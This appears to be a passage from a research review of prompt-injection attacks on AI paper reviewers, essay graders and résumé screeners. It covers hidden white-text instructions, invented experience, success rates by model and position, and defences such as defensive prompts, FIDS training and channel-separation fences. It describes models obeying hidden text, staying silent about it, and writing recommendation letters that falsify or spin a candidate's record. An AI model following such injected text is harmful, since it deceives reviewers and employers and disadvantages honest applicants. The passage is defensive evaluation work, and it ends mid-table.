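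Averaged over all frontier models, text at the beginning had the largest effect, followed by text in the middle and at the end. This order mostly describes Gemini 3 Pro, because Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 showed little sensitivity to position.

Other models do not share this pattern. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, the benchmark of 12 models, found that a command at the end raised the ratings of 91% of the papers that Gemini 3 Flash had rated low, compared with 73% for a command at the top and 58% for one in the middle. The end was therefore the best position for one Gemini 3 model and useless for another. The models may not be the only cause, since the experiments also differed in the instruction, the papers and the rating form. Within the Wharton experiment, Gemini 3 Pro reacted more to the research papers than to the student papers, but length may not be the reason, since the papers also differed in subject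 and quality.

*How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* (Torrielli, Locci and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,600 tests on ChatGPT and Gemini, using conference papers from before November 2022. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. The instructions worked better when placed early in a paper. These percentages are compliance rates, so they cannot be compared directly with the average rise in the Wharton scores.

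Grading can also be vulnerable to inserted instructions. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), an inserted demand for the maximum score raised essay scores by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, with increases ranging from 2 to 16 points. The grading prompt had no protection against such text.

### Newer models from the same families

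GPT-4o-mini was both the oldest and the smallest model in the Wharton experiment, so its weakness could come from its age or its size. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* helps separate the two because it includes small models from 2026. It hid a generic command in 898 conference papers and, for each model, looked at the papers that the model had rated below 8 without the command. The ranges below cover three sets of papers, from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025.

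| Model and release | Papers rated below 8 at baseline | Of these, rating rose | Of these, rating reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 88–97% | 7–13% | 0–5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 99–100% | 8–22% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | 53–100% | 9–13% | 0–8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025 | 13–44% | 73–74% | 63–69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, May 2026 | 14–48% | 74–79% | 63–71% |
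| Qwen3.5-9B, March 2026 | 6–29% | 36–78% | 25–68% |

The company that trained a model predicted the command's effect better than the model's size or release date did. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are both small and recent, but the command raised most of the low ratings on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and few on GPT-5.4-mini. Google's newer models also did no better than its older ones. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, from June 2025, the command raised 75% to 77% of the low ratings, about the same share as on its two successors.

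Part of the contrast comes from the ratings each model usually gave. Gemini 3 Flash rated only 13% of the ICLR 2025 papers below 8, so any change to the text might have returned some of them to its usual rating. GPT-5.4-mini almost never gave an 8, so its ratings below 8 were normal and had no such tendency to rise. A test with a harmless sentence in place of the instruction would have shown how many ratings rise anyway. But chance cannot explain all of Gemini 3 Flash's result, because an instruction to give a 10 raised every low rating.

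The same control would help interpret the result for GPT-5.4, at the other end of the table. GPT-5.4 raised its rating for 7% to 13% of the low-rated papers, but the benchmark doesn't report how many ratings fell. If about as many fell, the command had no effect on the average rating.

The command's success rate also varied with the set of papers. On GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, the command raised 59% of the ratings below 8 for ICLR 2023 papers but only 12% for ICLR 2025 papers, although both sets used the same rating scale and had more than 100 such ratings each. A success rate measured on one year's papers may therefore not hold for another year's.

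### Thirteen models and fifteen kinds of instruction

A model that resists one hidden command may still follow another. In *When Reject Turns into Accept*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested 15 kinds of hidden text on 13 models. Some of the texts disguised the request, some presented the review as a different task, and others supplied false evidence or endorsements. Software converted the PDFs to text before the models scored each paper on seven criteria, for a total of up to 35 points. Totals above 20 counted as acceptance.

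The eight open models, which anyone can download, were much easier to influence than the five commercial ones. For each open model, at least one kind of text raised the acceptance rate by 35 percentage points or more, and the largest rise was 86 points, on Mistral Small. Among the commercial models, the acceptance rate rose by at most 13 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2 on Claude Haiku 4.5. It did not change on GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini with any of the 15 kinds of text.

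The commercial results come from only 50 documents per model, 15 of which were blank conference templates. Sahoo and colleagues included the templates because accepting one would show that the model had stopped judging content. But authors do not submit blank templates, so the results are weaker evidence about real papers than the sample size suggests. The 13.04-point rise on Gemini 2.5 Pro equals 6 out of 46, which probably means that six more documents passed and four reviews were unusable.

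The zero changes in GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate may not mean that it resisted the hidden text. One kind of text raised its average total score by 1.84 points without changing the acceptance rate, which would happen if most of its totals were far from the threshold. In Keuper's experiment, the positive string had made the same model accept every paper. GPT-5 looks more resistant on both measures, since its scores hardly rose either.

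The open models Qwen3 and Gemma 3 are similar in size, with 30 billion and 27 billion parameters. One kind of text raised Qwen3's acceptance rate by 37.5 points, but 13 of the other 14 changed it by less than 4 points. Eight of the 15 raised Gemma 3's acceptance rate by more than 50 points. An author who chose one kind at random would usually fail with Qwen3 but succeed about half the time with Gemma 3.

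For Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, eleven very different texts each raised the acceptance rate by exactly 35.35 points. Sahoo and colleagues describe this as a collapse in which the model settles on one level of approval whatever the text contains. If so, Tulu 3 may have reacted to the presence of extra text rather than its meaning, and a neutral sentence might have had the same effect.

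A false claim that other researchers approved of the paper sometimes lowered its score. The average total fell by about 4 points on Falcon 3, another open model, and by almost 1 point on GPT-5. An author who adds such a claim without knowing which model the reviewer uses could get a lower score.

### Silent resistance

A model that resists a hidden instruction could still help the reviewer by reporting it. In the Wharton experiment, the frontier models mentioned the hidden text in only 1.4% of the gradings that contained it, or roughly 480 of 34,560. Opus 4.5, whose scores hardly changed, mentioned it in about 9 of 8,640.

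Wanjura and colleagues warn that a model can silently resist a hidden instruction without detecting it. The model may have recognised the instruction and ignored it, or read it as an odd part of the paper, and one can't tell which from the grade alone.

The models mentioned the inserted instruction 4.1% of the time when it was in the middle of a paper, but only 0.1% of the time when it was at the beginning or end. They mentioned the short instruction in 2.3% of cases and the long one in 0.6%. The long one told the model not to mention it, and some models may have followed that part even if they refused to give full marks.

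For a reviewer, this means that a normal-looking review is almost no evidence that the file is clean. Suppose that 1% of papers contain a hidden instruction, that the model mentions it in 1.4% of those cases, and that it never raises a false alarm. If the review doesn't mention hidden text, the probability that the paper contains some is

(0.01 × 0.986) / (0.01 × 0.986 + 0.99) = 0.00986,

or 0.99%, compared with 1% before the review.

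A model that resists a hidden order to give full marks may still follow other hidden instructions. Most models followed the harmless request that the organisers of ICML hid in submissions in 2026, and The Transmitter describes similar messages at NeurIPS as effective at catching reviewers who use AI. Newer models may have learned to reject requests for favourable treatment while still following those that look innocent.

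### When models notice the text and comply anyway

Two medical studies published in 2026 tested older models, but they provide evidence that the Wharton grades cannot. In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) used 180 cardiology and critical care manuscripts, half of them preprints and half published articles. In July and August 2025, they uploaded the manuscripts to four chat services as Word files and asked whether to accept or reject each one. They then inserted white text asking for the opposite recommendation.

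In a third round, they kept the hidden text but told the model to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript and to report it.

| Model | Recommendation changed, no warning | Recommendation changed, with warning | Noticed the hidden text, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57% | 39% | 99% |

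DeepSeek-V3 noticed the hidden text in most manuscripts and still changed its recommendation in all but one. Noticing an instruction and resisting it are therefore separate abilities. Opus 4.5 showed the reverse pattern in the Wharton test, where it resisted the instruction without mentioning it. Without the warning, Claude Opus 4 identified the text in 19 manuscripts and refused to review them, citing ethical violations. No other model did this.

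Overall, the recommendation changed in 84% of cases without the warning and 77% with it, and Tomazini and colleagues conclude that warning a model does not meaningfully help. But the models had initially accepted most manuscripts, so 643 of the 720 hidden instructions asked for a rejection. Real authors hide requests for acceptance, and for those the picture is different:

| Hidden text asked for | Changed, no warning | Changed, with warning |
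|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 550 of 643 (86%) | 522 of 643 (81%) |
| Acceptance | 58 of 77 (75%) | 31 of 77 (40%) |

The warning nearly halved the success of the instructions an author would use. On Claude Opus 4, it reduced the number of rejected manuscripts that changed to accepted from 15 of 32 to 3. The rejections are harder to interpret, because a model that finds hidden text might reject the paper to penalize tampering, and this looks the same as obeying an instruction to reject it.

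The acceptance figures are small and have a weak baseline. Each model reviewed each unaltered manuscript only once, so it might have accepted some of the manuscripts it rejected if it had reviewed them again without hidden text. GPT-4 accepted 85% of the unaltered manuscripts. If its decisions had been random, it would have accepted about 85% of the rejected manuscripts on a second review, not far below the 93% it accepted with the hidden text. Chance cannot explain the opposite change in the same way, because GPT-4 rejected only 15% of unaltered manuscripts but rejected 81% of the ones it had previously accepted when the hidden text was added.

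Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, planted errors in a urology paper to check whether hidden text makes a model miss them. They wrote four versions of the paper, one without flaws and the others with flaws in the methods, results or discussion. Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini reviewed them, 30 times under each condition.

A sentence in white text that praised the article and recommended acceptance without revision raised the share of acceptances from 0% to nearly 100%. On a scale from 1 to 5, average scores rose from 2.50 to 5.00 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 3.14 to 4.85 for GPT-4o-mini and from 4.00 to 4.99 for Claude 3 Haiku. Claude's score rose least, but its jump in acceptances looks most dramatic because recommending minor revisions did not count as acceptance.

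With the hidden text, the models found all the planted flaws in the methods section in 26% of reviews, down from 56% without it. They found at least one flaw in the results section in 62% of reviews, down from 74%. The hidden text affected the models' checking as well as their verdicts, though it affected the checking less. Choi and colleagues note that models recommended acceptance even when they had identified flaws.

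Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash still accepted every manuscript under a stricter reviewing prompt. GPT-4o-mini accepted almost none under that prompt, but it recommended minor revisions for the rest and gave higher scores than it did without the hidden text. These results all come from one paper, so the 30 repeats show how consistently the models treated that paper but can't show how they would treat others.

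### The newest models

No published experiment appears to have measured the effect of hidden instructions on reviews by models released since mid-2026. Developers do test such models' general resistance to prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from July 2026. On one benchmark, an attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases on the first attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt success rates were 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

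These tests are relevant because they also measure whether a model obeys text that did not come from its user. But they usually check whether an attacker can make the model do something plainly outside its task, such as leaking data. A reviewer has to give some rating, and a high one is a normal result, so a safeguard that looks for forbidden actions may miss a rating changed by hidden instructions.

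The number of attempts also differs. An author submits one file and does not see how the model reacts, so the first-attempt figure is the closer comparison unless several reviewers use models.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were tested both on a general prompt-injection benchmark and in the Wharton grading experiment, so the two kinds of test can be roughly compared. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan got past Opus 4.5's safeguards in 4.7% of single attempts and in 63% of cases within 100 attempts. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse. Opus 4.5 was also more resistant than Gemini 3 Pro in the Wharton experiment. But GPT-5.2, the successor to GPT-5.1, was nearly as resistant as Opus 4.5 in grading, so a poor result on a general benchmark need not mean a large effect on scores.

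Some developers publish too little for even this comparison. VentureBeat reports that Google's documentation for Gemini 3 describes greater resistance to prompt injection than earlier models had, but gives no absolute attack success rates by type of use.

The reviewing tests that include newer models now examine changes to visible text instead of hidden instructions. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes an experiment in which papers were rewritten in response to a model's feedback, without changing the scientific evidence. The rewriting raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10 across three reviewing models, more than four times the average rise in the Wharton experiment, although the papers and models differed. It also leaves no hidden text for a conference to find.

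*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers* (2026) tested how visible rhetoric influences GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and a Gemini 3.5 model. Some reviews were never produced, and many of these were for a single paper on how to make language models produce harmful answers, which quoted examples of harmful requests. This pattern is consistent with the models' safety mechanisms blocking the reviews, but the records don't establish the cause. A hidden instruction that triggered such a mechanism could leave an author without a review.

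## Résumés scored one at a time, and the defences tested on them

A language-model screener often decides whether one applicant suits one job. In December 2025, Mu and colleagues measured how often hidden text changes that decision. They also tested two defences and counted how many honest applicants each one caused the screener to reject.

### The screening task

Mu and colleagues collected 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job postings from 14 fields. Software paired each profile with the five jobs it resembled most and dropped weak pairs, so that each candidate could plausibly have applied for the job. The model read one job posting and one profile and gave the candidate one of three labels, from no match to strong match. An attack counted as successful if the label rose.

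The size of the test is unclear. The paper describes a random sample of 150 job-candidate pairs but compares the models' ordinary decisions on 463 pairs. The 150 is probably the number of jobs, because the paper also reports that one defence removed 0.3 suitable candidates per job across 150 jobs, which is about what 463 pairs would give.

Each profile received one of four kinds of hidden text:

- An instruction, which was a single sentence declaring the candidate a strong match.
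- Hidden keywords, copied from the job posting and repeated.
- Invented experience, in the form of a recent job that used the required skills.
- Changed job requirements, in the form of notices that the job was now open to beginners.

The text went at the beginning or end of the "About" section, in a field such as the candidate's name or location, or at the end of the profile. This made 16 combinations.

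The four kinds overlap. The invented experience came with a claim that the candidate met every requirement. The changed requirements included several orders to give everyone the top label, and they were many times longer than the one-sentence instruction. If they worked better, it could be because of their length or the repeated orders rather than the changes to the job's requirements.

The hidden text also never passed through a PDF. The paper's examples contain web-page code that makes text invisible and labels marking it as hidden. The paper mentions no step that removed these before the model read the profile. If they remained, the model had clues that text extracted from a real PDF would lack.

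### Which attacks worked

The test covered nine models. Three of them ran at two levels of step-by-step reasoning, so the table has twelve rows. It gives the attack success rate without any defence, averaged over the four positions.

| Model | Instruction | Hidden keywords | Invented experience | Changed job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% | 82.4% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
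| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, low reasoning | 16.2% | 8.5% | 21.3% | 74.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, high reasoning | 11.9% | 7.3% | 28.7% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, no reasoning | 32.5% | 22.5% | 46.2% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 23.3% | 14.3% | 32.8% | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B (distilled) | 29.9% | 18.5% | 38.0% | 52.9% |
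| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9% | 9.2% | 26.8% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |

Ten of the 48 rates exceed 80%, and eight of them are for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning. Seven rates are below 10%, six of them for hidden keywords and one for the instruction on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Even the low rates may overstate the effect, because the paper reports no test with a harmless sentence in place of the attack. Some of the 7% to 9% of candidates who rose with hidden keywords might have risen anyway.

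Invented experience worked better than the instruction in ten of the twelve rows. Claude 3.5 Haiku was one of the two exceptions, and the only model on which the instruction worked best. The advantage of invented experience matters for real hiring because most of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found contained no explicit instruction.

The success rates also depend on how many candidates each model initially rated as strong matches, since those candidates could not be rated higher but still count in the total. Mu and colleagues give the share of strong matches for three models, which is enough to calculate how many candidates could have been rated higher.

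| Model | Candidates who could rise | Rose with the changed job | Share of those who could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, no reasoning | 81.0% | 80.9% | Nearly 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B (distilled) | 65.9% | 52.9% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.7% | 50.8% | 51% |

The Qwen3 figure here comes from the defence tests, which were probably a larger run of the same model. DeepSeek promoted four fifths of the candidates it could have promoted and Gemini only half, although the two look equally vulnerable in the main results. The paper overstates Gemini's resistance to changed job requirements when it calls the model strongly robust to them, since Gemini promoted half the applicants who used them.

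### The odd results for GPT-5

GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning promoted between 92% and 97% of candidates, whatever the hidden text contained. Mu and colleagues suggest that this is because OpenAI's safety training teaches GPT-5 models to judge whether their output is harmful, and a favourable label for an applicant is harmless. But the same model with high reasoning, which had the same training, promoted only 21% on average.

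A list of keywords gives no instruction and still worked 94% of the time, so following instructions too readily can't fully explain the result either. The model may have reacted to almost any added text, as Tulu 3 seemed to do when Sahoo and colleagues tested it on papers. The baseline may also have been faulty. If the model's answers for the unaltered profiles failed to register and were counted as "no match", any later acceptance would look like a successful attack. The paper does not publish these baseline labels, so readers cannot check. Adding a harmless sentence to the profiles would have tested the first explanation, and running the unaltered profiles again would have tested the second.

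### Position, and the choice of model

The paper is inconsistent about where in a résumé hidden instructions work best. Its results section says that fields such as the name and location were the most vulnerable for most models, but its discussion says that the end of the résumé was consistently the most effective place. The published success rates are closer to the first claim, since they were highest for the fields in six of the twelve rows and for the end of the résumé in four.

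| Position | Average success rate over the twelve rows |
|---|---|
| Name, location and similar fields | 45.1% |
| End of résumé | 42.4% |
| Beginning of "About" section | 41.9% |
| End of "About" section | 35.7% |

The differences between models are much larger. The end of the résumé was the most effective place for a hidden instruction on GPT-4o mini, at 50.5%, and the least effective on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 13.7%.

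An honest applicant's chances also depended heavily on the model. On the 463 shared pairs, the distilled DeepSeek model accepted 80% of candidates, meaning it rated them potential or strong matches, while Qwen3 accepted 46% and Gemini 20%. Switching from Gemini to DeepSeek raised the acceptance rate more than most of the hidden texts did. All three models gave the same label in only 21% of cases.

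Three annotators with experience of hiring for software or machine-learning jobs also disagreed often. They judged 61 pairs, and all three agreed on whether the candidate was a match in only 25. They unanimously rejected 19 candidates, of whom Mu and colleagues report that the models accepted 5.3% without hidden text and 42.2% with it, averaged over all models and attacks.

This would be the study's best evidence that hidden text promotes clearly unsuitable people, but the figures may describe only one model, and perhaps not the right group of candidates. One candidate in 19 rounds to 5.3%, so a single model could easily produce that figure, while an average of twelve configurations would match it only by coincidence. The 42.2% figure is also the average success rate in the defence test, which covered one model and was not limited to these 19 candidates.

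### Whether reasoning helps

Mu and colleagues conclude that models that reason before they answer generally resist hidden text better, though the benefit varied widely by model. High reasoning cut the average success rate of attacks on GPT-5 mini from 95% to 21%, but on GPT-OSS only from 30.0% to 28.5%. It even made invented experience more effective on GPT-OSS.

The comparison of Qwen3 8B with and without reasoning uses very few candidates. All 16 published success rates for the version without reasoning, with and without a defensive prompt, are rounded multiples of 1.25%, as they would be if the researchers had tested only 20 candidates, each with four versions of the hidden text. The defence test is probably a larger run of this version, since both report the same share of accepted candidates, 46.2%. The average success rate in that run was 42.2%, compared with 34.5% for the version with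 reasoning, so reasoning still seems to help somewhat.

Another apparent advantage of reasoning disappears in the larger run, though. In the main results, a defensive prompt lowered the success rate by 10.5 points with reasoning and by 6.6 points without it. In the larger run, the prompt lowered the rate by 10.1 points without reasoning, close to the 10.5 points with reasoning.

*Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, February 2026) is a case study of what a reasoning model writes once hidden text has influenced it. It compared two versions of Qwen3 30B, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. Each version chose the best of three invented candidates for a data science job and wrote a letter recommending them. This task is closer to ranking applicants than to scoring them one at a time.

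The strongest candidate had a doctorate in computational linguistics. The weakest had a business degree with a mediocre grade, basic knowledge of SQL (a database language) and part-time work in a supermarket. Wirth hid white text in the weakest CV telling the model to select that candidate and play down the others. A longer version also told it how to present his weaknesses as strengths. The paper reports one letter from each model in each of three conditions (unaltered CVs, short text and longer text), six in total.

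Both models recommended the candidate with the doctorate when the CVs were unaltered, and both recommended the supermarket worker when either hidden text was added. Reasoning did not prevent the attack. The reasoning model's output described the supermarket worker as clearly unqualified when the CVs were unaltered, but with the hidden text it included a plan to make him look good.

In the letters written with the short text, the model that answered directly credited the candidate with Python experience that his CV did not mention. The reasoning model presented him as a native German speaker who would fit smoothly into an office in Mannheim. Wirth considers the reasoning model's approach more dangerous because it does not falsify the candidate's record and is harder to catch.

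But the argument is also easy to refute, because the candidate with the doctorate lived in Mannheim and spoke fluent German, while the recommended man lived in Cologne. A recruiter with the CVs could spot this as easily as the invented Python experience. The study did not ask recruiters to judge the letters, so it has no evidence on which letter would fool more people.

With the longer text, the reasoning model followed an instruction about the candidate's grade that the other model ignored. It also revealed the manipulation by writing that his basic SQL skills were "reframed as" something better. Wirth suspects that illogical instructions overload a reasoning model until it reveals them. One letter is too little evidence to establish that, and Wirth calls for a follow-up with more than 100 variations of the CVs.

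Two attempts are also too few to estimate reliably how often the model obeys. Both attacks succeeded, but that would happen about 5% of the time even if the true success rate were only 22%. The case study shows that reasoning does not make this model immune, but not whether reasoning makes an attack more or less likely to work. Testing that would take many repeated comparisons, like those Baxi and colleagues ran for rankings.

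### What the defences cost honest applicants

Mu and colleagues tested a defensive prompt, a form of training, and the two together. The prompt added one rule to the employer's request: the model should label anyone who tries to cheat the system as "no match".

The training method is called Foreign Instruction Detection through Separation (FIDS). The researchers took 10,000 general conversations, each containing a request and some material. They inserted a request from another conversation at a random point in the material and trained the model to point out the misplaced request. The added requests were harmless, so the model had to learn to recognise misplaced instructions rather than malicious ones. The training required no résumés, but an employer must be able to adjust the model's weights, which commercial services often do not allow.

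The table shows the results for what was probably Qwen3 8B without reasoning. The last row expresses the model's acceptance rate for unaltered profiles as a number per 1,000 honest applicants.

| | No defence | Defensive prompt | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of instruction | 30.6% | 18.8% | 16.0% | 9.1% |
| Success of hidden keywords | 16.3% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| Success of invented experience | 41.1% | 21.0% | 24.5% | 7.0% |
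| Success of changed job | 80.9% | 80.7% | 54.6% | 41.1% |
| Average success | 42.2% | 32.1% | 26.8% | 16.0% |
| Honest applicants accepted, per 1,000 | 462 | 337 | 359 | 268 |

The paper's abstract says that the prompt reduced attacks by 10.1% and increased false rejections by 12.5%, but both figures are percentage points. In relative terms, the prompt prevented 24% of the successful attacks and rejected 27% of the honest applicants who would otherwise have passed. Training did better on both measures, preventing 36% of the successful attacks and rejecting 22% of those honest applicants. Combining the two prevented 62% of the attacks and rejected 42% of the applicants.

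An employer with 1,000 honest applicants would lose 125 acceptable candidates by adding the prompt, 103 by using the trained model, and 194 by doing both. What the employer gains depends on how many applicants cheat. Let p be the share who hide text, a the drop in attack success and h the drop in honest acceptances. A defence prevents more successful attacks than it costs honest passes only if

p × a > (1 − p) × h, or p > h / (a + h).

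For the prompt, this gives 0.125 / (0.101 + 0.125) = 55%, so more than half of the applicants would have to cheat. The threshold is 40% for training and 42% for the combination. Zhang and colleagues found hidden text in about 1% of real résumés. At that rate, ten of 1,000 applicants would hide text, and the prompt would stop about one successful attack and turn away about 124 honest people.

This calculation counts a prevented attack and a lost honest applicant as equally important, which an employer may not. Some of the prevented attacks would only have turned a potential match into a strong one. But the gap at 1% is so wide that no reasonable weighting would make the prompt worth using as an automatic filter on this model.

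However, some of the 125 may have been poor candidates whom the undefended model wrongly accepted. The rejections are compared with the model's own earlier decisions, not with a reliable judgement of who could do the job.

The success rates under the defences may make the defences look more effective than they are, for a related reason. The paper does not say whether the baseline for a defended model is its label with or without the defence. If it is the label without the defence, a prompt that made the model stricter with everyone would appear to stop attacks. To rule this out, researchers could apply the defence to both versions of each profile and compare the labels.

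The prompt's side effects could also be very different on other models. On GPT-4o mini, it lowered the average attack success rate from 39% to 12%, and the rate for attacks that changed the job requirements from 97.5% to 44.2%. The success rate of that same attack hardly changed in the Qwen3 test. But the paper reports how often honest résumés were accepted under the prompt for only one model, and not for GPT-4o mini. If GPT-4o mini had rejected almost everyone under the prompt, its attack success rate would have fallen too.

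The rule's wording probably contributed to the false rejections, because it did not define cheating. The model could answer only with one of the three labels, so an employer could not tell a suspected cheat from an unqualified applicant. Telling the model to ignore hidden text, or to flag it for a person, might lead it to reject fewer honest applicants, but the study did not test either instruction.

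### Keeping the applicant's text out of the instructions

*ResumeShield*, published in September 2026, proposes a defence called channel separation, or a fence, which does not depend on the model recognising cheats. The employer's software places the résumé between two markers, and the employer's instructions tell the model to treat everything between them as data and never obey it. The software also deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé, so that an applicant cannot end the protected section early. The defence adds about 55 tokens and requires no training, so it would work with commercial models.

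The paper compares the fence with three filters. One removes text a browser would not display, another cleans up invisible and lookalike characters, and the third deletes phrases that seem to address the evaluator. The benchmark has 104 computer-generated résumés, 32 of them clean. The other 72 contain instructions delivered in nine ways, half in well-known wording and half rephrased to avoid the filters.

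| Defence | Successful attacks | Share of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 100% |
| Deleting suspicious phrases only | 44 | 61.1% |
| Removing undisplayed text only | 24 | 33.3% |
| All three filters | 12 | 16.7% |
| Fence only | 0 | 0% |
| Filters and fence | 0 | 0% |

The screener in this benchmark, though, is a short program rather than a language model. It follows any instruction it recognises outside the fence and ignores all instructions inside it. These rules guarantee the fence's 0% attack success rate, however many documents are tested. *ResumeShield* acknowledges this and predicts a rate above zero on a real model.

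It still maintains that one finding should carry over, namely that the fence beats the filters. The simulation can't establish that either. Suppose a real model follows a share r of hidden instructions without a fence and a share q with one. If the filters let 16.7% of instructions through, and the model follows those as often as any others, the success rates are

filters only: 0.167 × r

fence only: q.

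The fence is better only if q is less than a sixth of r. The program sets r to 1 and q to 0, but nobody has measured q for this fence on a real model. Mu and colleagues' prompt put the candidate's details under their own heading, after the job requirements, and most of their models still responded to changed requirements in at least half of cases. Their prompt did not declare the profile untrusted, so a proper fence might do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that q is close to zero.

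Removing undisplayed text left 24 successful attacks, which matches the number of documents that used the three methods a browser would still display: ordinary visible text, text with invisible characters between the letters, and text with lookalike letters. The remaining filters stopped 12 of these, which fits the number in well-known wording, and the other 12 passed. So the filters stopped every instruction that was hidden from a human reader, and the fence outperformed them only on rephrased instructions that anyone could see on the page.

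The detector in *ResumeShield* flagged 68 of the 72 attacks and missed four, all of them rephrased instructions in plain view. *ResumeShield* argues that an applicant who rephrases an instruction to avoid suspicious wording, and leaves it visible to avoid concealment checks, exposes it to any recruiter who opens the file. This argument is more convincing than the success rates because it depends on the applicant's situation and not on the simulated screener. However, it doesn't cover PDFs with altered fonts, which can hide an instruction without invisible text.

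The detector raised no false alarms on the 32 clean résumés, but a detector that wrongly flagged 8.9% of honest applicants would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 32. The clean résumés were also short (the average across the whole benchmark was under 500 characters) and came from the same project as the detector. Real résumés vary much more in layout and wording. Real attacks vary as well. Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026), in *RAPIDS*, found that a list of 35 known phrases caught only 37% of a sample of real résumés with injected instructions.

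*ResumeShield* recommends sending flagged résumés to a person together with the evidence, so the detector need not reject anyone, whatever its true error rate. This would avoid the automatic rejections that made the defensive prompt by Mu and colleagues so harmful. At a false-alarm rate of 8.9%, the employer would read 89 extra résumés per 1,000 honest applicants instead of losing those 89 candidates.

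A fence also does not protect against hidden keywords and invented jobs, because the model would still read them as part of the résumé. Removing text that does not appear on the page would deal with both, and with hidden instructions. But the current version of *ResumeShield* cannot do this for PDF or Word files, which many people use for their résumés.

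## Résumés ranked against each other

A screener that scores résumés one at a time, like the one Mu and colleagues tested, can call every applicant a strong match, but in a ranking, an applicant who rises pushes someone else down. In a study published at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, Baxi and colleagues measured how far one added sentence moves a résumé up a ranking of ten, and what happens when several applicants add it.

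### The ranking task

Baxi and colleagues used a real job posting from a tile company in New York for an IT support specialist with at least five years of experience. They wrote synthetic résumés from a single template and tested GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They gave each model ten résumés at a time as plain text and prompted it to rank all ten without ties and justify each place in two or three sentences.

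The researchers added one of two sentences near the top or bottom of a résumé. The descriptive sentence described the candidate as exceptionally well qualified. The instruction told the model to rank the candidate above all the others, whatever the résumé contained.

Neither sentence was hidden as white or tiny text. The results are still relevant to hidden text, because a model that works from extracted text receives the same words either way. But they only show how a sentence affects the model once the model has received it.

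The study's two measures are

rank gain = rank without the text − rank with the text, averaged over all rounds

success rate = share of rounds with a rank gain above zero.

The published figures are averages over the résumés in a group.

### Ten equal candidates

In the first test, all ten candidates had five years of experience and one of them added a sentence.

| Model and added text | Average rank gain | Success rate | Average place with the text |
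|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, descriptive sentence | 4.158 | 86.2% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, instruction | 4.086 | 85.4% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, descriptive sentence | 0.638 | 7.4% | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instruction | 2.364 | 59.7% | 3.1 |

DeepSeek's gains of about four places out of ten are 92% and 91% of the maximum possible gain of 4.5, the distance from the average rank of 5.5 to first place. The success rate cannot exceed 90%, because the résumé already ranked first cannot rise, and DeepSeek reached 86% and 85%.

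GPT-4o-mini's result for the descriptive sentence is odd. If a résumé rose in only 7.4% of rounds and the average gain over all rounds was 0.638, the rises must have averaged at least

0.638 / 0.074 = 8.6 places.

The largest possible rise is nine places, so most of these résumés must have jumped from last place to first. Either the sentence had almost no effect except on the last-ranked résumé, or one of the two figures is wrong, and the individual rankings would show which.

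The candidates in the equal pools also differ in little besides the added sentence, so any extra sentence might be enough to break a tie. DeepSeek's results would fit that explanation, since the instruction and the descriptive sentence produced nearly identical gains, but Baxi and colleagues did not test a neutral sentence. On GPT-4o-mini the wording clearly mattered, because the instruction gained almost four times as many places as the descriptive sentence.

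### When half the candidates are stronger

In the second test, five candidates had ten years of experience and five had five years. If the model ranks the five more experienced candidates first, their average rank is 3, so they can rise at most 2 places on average. The other five have an average rank of 8 and can rise up to 7 places on average.

| Model and added text | Gain, stronger five (ceiling 2) | Gain, weaker five (ceiling 7) | Average of both groups | Gain in the equal pool |
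|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, descriptive sentence | 1.456 | 3.038 | 2.247 | 4.158 |
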